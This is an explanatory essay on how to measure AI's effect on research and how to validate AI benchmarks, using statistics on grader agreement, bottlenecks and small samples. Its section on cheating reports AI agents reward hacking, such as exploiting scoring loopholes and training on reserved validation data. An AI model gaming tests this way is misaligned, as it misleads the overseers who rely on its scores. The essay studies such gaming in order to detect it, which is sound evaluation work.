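For six months, economists seemed to have the trial they needed, one linking AI research assistance to economic value. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent applications and 17% more product prototypes. Leading economists praised the paper.

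In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from a public preprint server and from consideration at a leading economics journal. MIT gave no details, citing student privacy. The paper's figures are therefore not evidence for or against AI's contribution to research.

This could happen even if the statistics looked sound. Readers could check whether the paper's methods suited the data it described, but they could not check that the experiment had taken place, because the company was anonymous and its records were private. For a study like this, someone other than the author needs to confirm that the company exists, that it randomised access to the tool, and that the data came from its systems. An editor or auditor can do this without naming the company publicly. The company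 should also register its plan before introducing the tool, as medical researchers do with trials.

The study's central measure, the number of materials discovered, also needed outside checks. A program can propose thousands of new crystal structures, so the count means little unless someone has made the materials and tested their properties. An auditor could have picked 30 of them at random and asked to see the samples and laboratory notebooks. Specialists could then have judged how new and useful those materials were without knowing which scientists had used AI.

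The same questions apply to figures from AI laboratories. Unlike the materials company, OpenAI and Anthropic are known organisations that vouch for their figures, but outsiders still can't draw their own sample of tasks and grade it.

### From saved hours to more results

Suppose a trial has shown beyond doubt that AI saves time on half of a research project. If that half becomes ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

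1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8

times as fast. Kwa, who works at METR, applies similar reasoning to code. If half of the work isn't coding and every result needs both halves, faster coding can't more than double the output. A laboratory that reports many times more code per engineer must then be writing code that contributes less per line, unless the rest of its work has sped up too. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

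The main disagreement is about how rigid the bottleneck is. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents an economic model in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The 1.8 figure assumes that each result needs a fixed amount of both kinds of work. If researchers can partly make up for scarce thinking with cheap experiments, the gain is larger. For example, if output depends on the geometric mean of the two speeds, the gain is √(10 × 1), or about 3.2. A computer scientist who can run a thousand variants may be closer to that figure, while an ecologist waiting for rain will be closer to 1.8 or below. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also expect returns to vary by field and stage of research, with AI helping more in designing things than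 in finding questions.

Measuring the output directly avoids having to guess how strong the bottleneck is. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Globaia, METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. That would mean AI added roughly 0.7 times the historical rate and other causes added about 0.2. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

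The interval includes 2, so the estimate can't settle whether the pace of progress has doubled, a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In August the company had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's measure is based on models' scores on tasks with clear goals, and it is harder to say whether the company's researchers have also learned more per month.

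In science more broadly, any extra output is hard to see. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed papers and abstracts on a large preprint server and found that papers don't seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Output per author has risen since November 2022, but mostly because papers have more authors. If four people who each wrote one paper now sign all four, output per author quadruples while the number of papers stays the same. The analysis dates from June 2026, before the autumn's large releases of mathematical results, and counting tables would miss any improvement in their content.

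### Pricing an idea

Counting results treats them all as equally valuable, but *Does AI speed up research?* points out that a few ideas may account for most of the value of research. Suppose a laboratory has 99 ideas worth $10,000 each and one worth $10 million. If AI helps it produce another 99 ordinary ideas, the number of ideas nearly doubles, but their total value rises by only 9%. One more idea like the best one would raise the total value by 91%, but a trial would need an enormous sample to detect a change in how often such ideas occur.

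The same essay describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, in which an agent improving an algorithm is like a robot picking apples. The robot picks every apple up to a certain height, including those people have overlooked, but can't reach the rest. The value of the agent's help therefore depends on how much easy work is left. An agent might make a neglected program ten times faster but find nothing to improve in one that specialists have tuned for years. Multiplying the gain from the neglected program by the number of programs in a company would badly overestimate the benefit.

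The value of AI assistance can be estimated, without valuing the ideas it helps produce, by asking what people would give up for it. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, however, and the respondents build these agents for a living. Companies' accounts offer a less subjective measure. Fortune (2026) pointed to a table in an OpenAI report on business use of ChatGPT that showed no statistically significant correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. Other differences between companies could hide a real benefit, and revenue would be a poor measure for a research department whose work takes ten years to reach the market.

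Some research takes far longer than that to produce benefits. The 3SUM result depended on a 1982 method of multiplying matrices. Nobody could have included that use in an estimate of the method's value in 1982, and it's still impossible to say how much of the new result's value belongs to the method. Discounting accounts for the delay, but it doesn't help predict how large a benefit will be or whether there will be one. At 5% a year, a benefit of $1 million in ten years is worth about $614,000 today.

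Funders could collect better evidence by using a lottery to give some grant winners access to AI, then following those with and without access for ten years. They could first count papers, then check whether other researchers had used the results, and later count patents or treatments. The AI systems in the trial would be long obsolete by the time the most informative data were available, but funders would learn which early measures had predicted lasting value and could use them to judge newer systems sooner.

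## How to establish that a test is valid

Validating a test means collecting evidence for the conclusion people want to draw from its scores. For example, a funder might follow grant winners for ten years to learn which early measures predicted lasting value. Several cheaper checks can expose a bad test sooner.

### From a score to a conclusion

Psychologists developed the theory of validation for tests of qualities such as intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can measure directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that validating such a test requires a theory of how the quality relates to observable behavior, and evidence that the scores fit that theory. Samuel Messick later treated all such evidence as part of one argument about whether a particular interpretation and use of the scores is justified.

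*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how Wallach and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to AI. Testers start with everything people might mean by a term and narrow it to one definition for one purpose before they build the test and collect scores. Suppose a company claims that its agent can produce publishable ideas in bird acoustics, the field of the invented project.

| Level | In this case |
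|---|---|
| Background concept | Anything people mean by a publishable idea, from "reviewers would accept it" to "it would change how others work" |
| Systematised concept | An idea that, if competent researchers spent three months on it, would lead to a paper most specialists would accept |
| Instrument | 60 topics, the agent's instructions and harness, and an AI judge with a scoring form |
| Measurements | The judge approves 12 of the 60 ideas |

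The company's argument goes from the bottom of the table to the top and can fail at each step. The judge may be wrong about the 12 ideas, the 60 topics may not represent the field, and a paper that specialists would accept may be of little use to anyone.

Many developers never write down the second level. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of a predictive benchmark: a learning problem, data divided into training and evaluation sets, a metric and a public leaderboard. A developer can supply all four without defining the ability the score is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks. According to Branford and Kraft, more than half of the benchmarks relied on a contested definition or none at all, and slightly under half came with no justification or evidence of construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban,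 2026) reports that the review also found that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A contested definition is not always a fault. Researchers will never fully agree on what "publishable" means, but a tester who chooses one meaning lets others see what the score covers.

### Five checks on one claim

Testers could check the company's claim in the following order, which runs roughly from the cheapest study to the most expensive.

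| Evidence | Study | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Specialists sort the field's recent papers by type of problem and compare them with the 60 topics | Common types of problem are missing |
| Agreement between graders | Several specialists and the AI judge grade the same ideas separately | Specialists agree little more than chance would predict, or the judge agrees with them much less than they agree with one another |
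| Correlation with related tests | At least 20 agents take this test and another test of ideas with a different kind of grader | Agents that do well on one do no better than others on the second |
| Separation from other abilities | The same agents take tests of coding and general knowledge | Those tests predict the success of an agent's ideas just as well |
| Prediction of later outcomes | Researchers carry out some high-scoring and some low-scoring ideas | The high-scoring ideas turn out no better |

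The first check applies to research stages as well as topics. Written proposals test forming an idea and designing experiments on paper. They can support the company's claim about its agent's ideas, but not a claim that the agent knows which topics matter, because the testers chose the topics.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares benchmarks of general ability to a museum in a children's story that is meant to show everything in the world. Any real collection of tasks is finite and specific. A claim about bird acoustics is much narrower, but the same problem arises if 30% of the field's papers explain why existing methods fail and none of the test's 60 topics is of that kind. The company could then add such topics or narrow its claim.

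### How well graders agree

Two graders who reject nearly every idea will agree most of the time even if they choose at random which few to accept. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *o* is the share of cases on which two graders agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two conference committees review the same 200 papers, each accepts 50, and they disagree about 50 of the 200, roughly as in the NeurIPS experiments. They agree on 75% of the papers. By chance they would both accept 0.25 × 0.25 of the papers and both reject 0.75 × 0.75, so they would agree on 62.5%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.33.

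*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for exploratory tests and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. Alpha is a related statistic that gives nearly the same figure here. One committee's decision is therefore a poor measure of whether work is publishable, even when humans did the work.

Averaging the scores of several committees would make them more reliable. By a standard formula, the average of *k* equally good graders has a reliability of *k*κ/(1 + (*k* − 1)κ), which reaches 0.80 with eight committees. Testers could save money by asking narrower questions, such as whether a proposal includes a control for the main rival explanation. Specialists would probably agree more often on these, but their answers would be weaker evidence of whether the idea is publishable.

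The right statistic for measuring agreement between graders depends on how the testers organise the grading. Cohen's kappa is for two fixed graders who sort every idea into categories. Fleiss' kappa is for larger panels whose members may change, provided every idea gets the same number of grades. Conference papers often get different numbers of reviews, on a scale such as 1 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha suits these because it allows for missing grades and treats a 6 and a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 and a 9. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers about evaluating agents reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers by hand, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

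High agreement among graders does not establish that a test is valid if they all make the same mistake. Nam and colleagues report that 72.1% of the papers by Google's ScientistTwo met the acceptance standard of the Stanford reviewing tool. To claim that these papers are publishable, they would need evidence that the tool's verdicts match those of specialists. But in ResearchArena, the tool barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones.

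Testers can correct a biased AI judge by having experts grade a small sample, but this saves only a limited amount of expert work. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that when the systems being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of expert grades. A tester with 100 expert grades and 10,000 AI grades then knows no more than one with 200 expert grades.

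### Agreement among 56 benchmarks

If two tests measure the same ability, they should rank agents in much the same order, and a test of something else should rank them differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Seventeen of the benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities, such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 were meant to measure aspects of safety, such as bias. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four with formatting problems, then grouped the benchmarks by concept and compared the rankings.

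The capability benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, but the reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities in these models. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed weakly or not at all. One popular bias benchmark agreed more with the reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Its questions describe ambiguous situations, so a model can choose the biased answer simply because it reasons badly.

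Desai and colleagues divided benchmarks into those graded by an AI judge and the rest. This division predicted which benchmarks agreed with each other, but sharing a concept did not. When they used three categories of format instead, sharing a concept had some effect, but only about half as much as sharing a format.

This finding calls for caution with research tests, many of which use AI judges. Two tests of ideas may rank agents alike because both judges give higher scores to the same style of writing. The study gives no direct evidence on this, because it excluded multi-step tasks and tasks that needed human graders. It also did not control for general ability, which could explain why reasoning and knowledge looked alike. But benchmarks can separate concepts when developers design them to. For example, benchmarks of refusing harmful requests and benchmarks of refusing harmless ones gave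 nearly opposite rankings, as intended.

Testers can separate the effect of ability on scores from the effect of the grading method by measuring several abilities with several methods, a design Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959. To test the company's claim, agents could submit ideas and finished analyses, and specialists and an AI judge could each grade both. The invented correlations below show what to look for.

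| Scores compared across agents | If the tests measure ability | If they measure the judge's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas graded by specialists, and ideas graded by the AI judge | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ideas and analyses, both graded by the AI judge | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Ideas graded by specialists, and analyses graded by the AI judge | 0.3 | 0.3 |

### Separating ideas from general ability

Testers can design a test to separate a model's ideas from its coding, as TasteVal does by giving every model the same Coder. General ability is harder to separate out, because no agent has ideas without it, but statistics can show whether a test of ideas measures anything that an ordinary exam doesn't.

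Let *a* be the correlation between agents' idea scores and the later success of their ideas, *b* the correlation between idea scores and exam scores, and *c* the correlation between exam scores and later success. Among agents with the same exam score, the correlation between idea scores and success is then

(*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.7, this comes to 0.04/√(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.09. The idea test predicts almost nothing that the exam didn't already predict, although its correlation of 0.6 made it look useful.

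With 20 agents, the standard error of that 0.09 is about 0.25, so the true value could be substantial. Agents from the same company also resemble one another, so the 20 agents provide less information than 20 independent observations would. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models instead of single models.

If the exam predicts success just as well, the idea test is redundant, but the agent's ideas may still be good. A funder who only wants publishable ideas has no reason to care whether they come from a special talent or from general ability.

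### Whether scores predict results

Carrying out the ideas gives the most direct evidence of whether a test that scores research ideas is valid. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' scores for proposals mostly predicted the scores for finished projects only weakly, so an AI judge that perfectly imitated those reviewers would have been a weak predictor too.

To check the company's claim, testers would need to carry out some of the 48 ideas that the judge rejected as well as some of the 12 it approved. If 3 of the 12 approved ideas led to acceptable papers, but a quarter of the rejected ideas did too, the judge would not have picked out the better ideas. The researchers doing the work and the specialists grading the papers should not know the judge's verdicts, since people may try harder on an idea they believe is good.

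A study needs about 85 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between scores and outcomes. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, that would cost roughly $225,000, excluding computing and reviews. A developer could reasonably spend this once to validate a judge that it plans to use on thousands of ideas. It would have to repeat the study when agents changed substantially, because a judge that recognises an old model's weak ideas may miss the subtler faults in a new model's ideas.

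### How much fifteen failures rule out

In *Into the Unknown*, each agent wrote one paper on each of 15 research directions, and no paper met all three conditions. An agent with a true success rate *p* fails all 15 tasks with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁵, if the tasks are independent. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 18%, so the result rules out only success rates above about 18% for each agent, with 95% confidence.

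| Result | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| No success in 2 tasks | 78% |
| No success in 15 tasks | 18% |
| No success in 59 tasks | 5% |
| No success in 135 tasks | 2.2% |

A single success is weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds on 1 of 15 tasks has shown that success is possible, but its true success rate could be as low as 0.3%.

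The last row of the table doesn't apply to the 135 papers. They came from nine different agents, so they don't measure any one agent's success rate. They also cover only 15 directions. If a direction was impossible, or one of its conditions unreasonable, all nine papers on it would fail for the same reason, and the other eight failures would add no information to the first.

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation ρ between results on the same task. With *N* papers in groups of *m*, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly

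*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The 135 papers count as 135 trials if ρ is 0 and as 15 if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 135/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 27 trials, and the upper limit on the average success rate of agents like these nine is 10.5%.

When every paper fails, the pass rates can't show what ρ is, but the grades for individual conditions can, because they show whether different agents failed the same conditions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that nobody can properly assess claims about a benchmark's validity without results for each item. The team behind the paper has started a public archive with over 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 test items.

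Repeated runs raise the same difficulty. In ResearchArena, Zhang and colleagues had each agent write three papers on each of 13 topics. With no successes in 39 papers, the upper limit on an agent's success rate is 7% if the papers are independent and 21% if the three papers on a topic always succeed or fail together. More runs would make the estimate for those 13 topics more precise, but making it more representative of computer science would require more topics.

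*TasteVal* uses a good method to allow for the chance that eight other tasks would have given a different answer. To calculate its intervals, Jaffe and Sherburn drew a new sample from the eight tasks, then from the runs within each task, and repeated this 1,000 times.

None of these calculations corrects for a biased choice of tasks. Scientists with similar backgrounds proposed the 15 directions, so the 18% limit applies to directions like theirs, not to science in general.

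### Why TasteVal and the shadow evaluations disagree

In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 made better use of computing than the best human experts. But in the shadow evaluations, authors rejected both of the main papers, and in InnovationEval, the best agent achieved only 15% of a published method's gain. At least four differences between the tests could explain why their results differ.

One difference is the version of the model. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed in the other two tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model with results on all three tests, fell short in each. TasteVal put its efficiency at 0.59 of the expert baseline, though the interval just includes 1. Its results differ more in the size of the shortfall than in whether there is one.

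Grading could account for much of that remaining difference. Sol's final results in TasteVal were 92% as good as the experts', but in InnovationEval it achieved 15% of the human gain. Both percentages measure progress from a starting point to a human result, but TasteVal starts from a deliberately weak solution and InnovationEval from a strong existing method. Suppose a weak solution scores 0, a strong existing method 80, the best human method 100 and an agent 83. The agent would get 83% by TasteVal's measure and (83 − 80)/(100 − 80) = 15% by InnovationEval's. In the shadow evaluations, specialists instead graded whether the work answered a question and was original.

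The type of task probably matters too. TasteVal normally gives the agent a score after each experiment, and Opus 5.0 appeared to do worse without those scores. The last possible factor is the harness, since TasteVal supplies a separate Coder, while agents in the other tests did their own programming. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one shadow evaluation, they changed both the model and the harness, so their effects can't be separated.

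Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers, which will help show whether newer models do better. But one of the original two papers has since become public, so future models may have been trained on it.

A single experiment could separate all four explanations. Testers would collect 12 unpublished research questions on which progress can be measured as a number. The accuracy alarm from the shadow evaluations would have qualified, since a program can count how often an alarm is right. Each question would come in two versions, one with a score after every experiment and one without. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 would attempt both versions in two harnesses, one with a separate Coder and one without. The resulting 2 × 2 × 2 × 12 = 96 runs would cost up to $288,000 in model credits at the shadow evaluations' budget. A program and a group of specialists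 would then grade every result, and the specialists would not know which agent had produced it.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Type of task | Both models do well with the score and badly without it |
| Model version | Opus 5.5 does well on both versions of a question, and Opus 4.8 on neither |
| Harness | The same model does much better in one harness than in the other |
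| Grading | The program rates results as near expert level, but specialists reject the same results |

Several explanations could be right at once. For example, the newer model might do well without a score only if it also had a Coder. The experiment would still leave out questions that nobody can turn into a number, like the one about personality traits, and agents may be weakest on those.

### Comparing agents with people

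A human comparison group makes a vague standard measurable. If specialists accept 20% of an agent's ideas, the ideas may be poor or the specialists may be strict. If the same specialists, without knowing who produced each idea, also accept 20% of ideas from published researchers in the field, there is good evidence that the agent's ideas are about as good as the researchers'.

How testers summarise the human results can change a test's conclusion. TasteVal had 24 experts for eight tasks, or three per task on average, and used the best attempt at each task as its baseline. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a model that matched the average expert would fall short of the baseline. The best attempt is a reasonable baseline for testing whether AI beats top researchers, but not for testing whether it could do a typical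 researcher's job.

The AI and the people it is compared with must also work under equal conditions. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell the Coder whether it was working for a person or a model, so this information could not bias its help. Experts were not allowed to use AI to plan or interpret experiments. This makes the test a clean comparison of AI with unaided people, but fewer and fewer researchers work that way. A laboratory deciding whether to let an agent run projects alone would also want to compare it with experts who use AI as they normally do.

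### Cheating and other shortcuts

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the task doesn't permit or its designers didn't intend. It can make a weak agent look inventive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by agents to AI research and development tasks and found a really new approach in only three. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to find a valid new method. A tester who looks for originality among unusual high-scoring solutions may therefore find mostly reward hacks.

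Some shortcuts break no explicit rule. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of improvements to machine learning methods, rejects solutions whose models exceed a size limit. Without this check, agents could score higher just by submitting a larger model, without improving the method.

In TasteVal, an auditor based on Opus 5.5 reads the records of every run, and people confirm each violation it reports. A third of the invalid submissions had trained on validation data that the rules reserved for checking progress. The auditor found no violations in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0. People review only the reported cases, so they would not discover cheating that the auditor missed. The auditor might also share the blind spots of the model it is based on. Testers could measure the auditor's miss rate by planting known violations among the runs.

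A check that takes even less effort is to run an agent that does nothing. Caban cites a study in which such an agent passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks, so a score of 40% on those tasks would be almost no evidence of ability.

### Secret tasks, new tasks and registration

TasteVal keeps its tasks secret to prevent contamination, but outsiders then can't check what the tasks cover. Testers could let independent specialists inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish each task after retiring it. Running a company's model on the company's servers also reveals the tasks to the company, so testers need an agreement that it won't keep the data or train on it.

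Replacing tasks regularly solves more of the problem. The shadow evaluations can continue with new unpublished papers as long as authors are willing to take part. But if an agent scores 30% this year and its predecessor scored 40% last year, the tasks may have become harder. Testers can find out by running last year's agent on this year's tasks, if its developer still makes it available.

Even new tests can be saturated. Ulurmak and Kurban report a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 42.9% of those less than two years old were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Other tests go out of date because nobody repeats them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later results for several tests that used models from 2024 and 2025, including PaperBench and the study in which researchers carried out ideas generated by AI.

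Registering a test in advance prevents testers from changing the claim after seeing the scores. For the bird acoustics claim, the company would record the exact model, the topics, the number of attempts, its definition of "publishable", the harness, the graders and the result that would count as failure. It would also state how it would treat refusals and crashed runs, since leaving them out can raise a success rate considerably. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend that safety researchers fix the number of attempts before testing a model.

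Recording the exact model is important because companies can switch models between tests. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results for Llama 4. A registered plan would have made the switch easy to spot.

### Training towards the test, and what rankings still show

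Even an honestly reported score loses meaning if developers train a model specifically for the test. Suppose the company trains its agent on thousands of proposals graded by the same AI judge that the test uses. The agent may learn which phrases the judge scores highly, so that more of its ideas pass even though no more of them would work. Evaluators could detect this by comparing the agent's gains on familiar and unfamiliar tests. If its score rises by 20 points with the old judge but by only 3 points when specialists grade new topics, most of the gain is specific to the original test.

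Hardt thinks that models can keep the same ranking even when their scores change. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. His evidence in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* comes mainly from image recognition. Models' accuracy changes from one set of images to another, even when the sets are similar, but the order of the models mostly stays the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

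Hardt does not extend this conclusion to current language models. Their developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained more on similar tasks. Combining many tasks into one ranking also means that adding weaker models can reverse the order of two models whose own results have not changed. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. Its average rank is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33, ahead of B's 1.67. Now add two weaker models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, while B's is still 1.67, so B now leads.

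Giving every model the same practice can make rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks' practice data before testing them. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement with a method that needs no practice data.

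The models in the 2025 study were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice. Only the companies that own closed models can retrain them freely, and giving a model a fair amount of practice on long research projects would be expensive. The method also measures a model's potential after training, but a laboratory that will use the model as sold needs to know how well it works now.

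*Into the Unknown* offers a little evidence that Hardt's distinction holds for research agents. Changing the judge doubled the number of papers that passed on integrity, but both judges ranked the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest. A laboratory choosing between agents might find such a ranking somewhat useful. A ranking alone can't support the company's claim about publishable ideas, because the best of nine agents may still produce nothing that specialists would publish.
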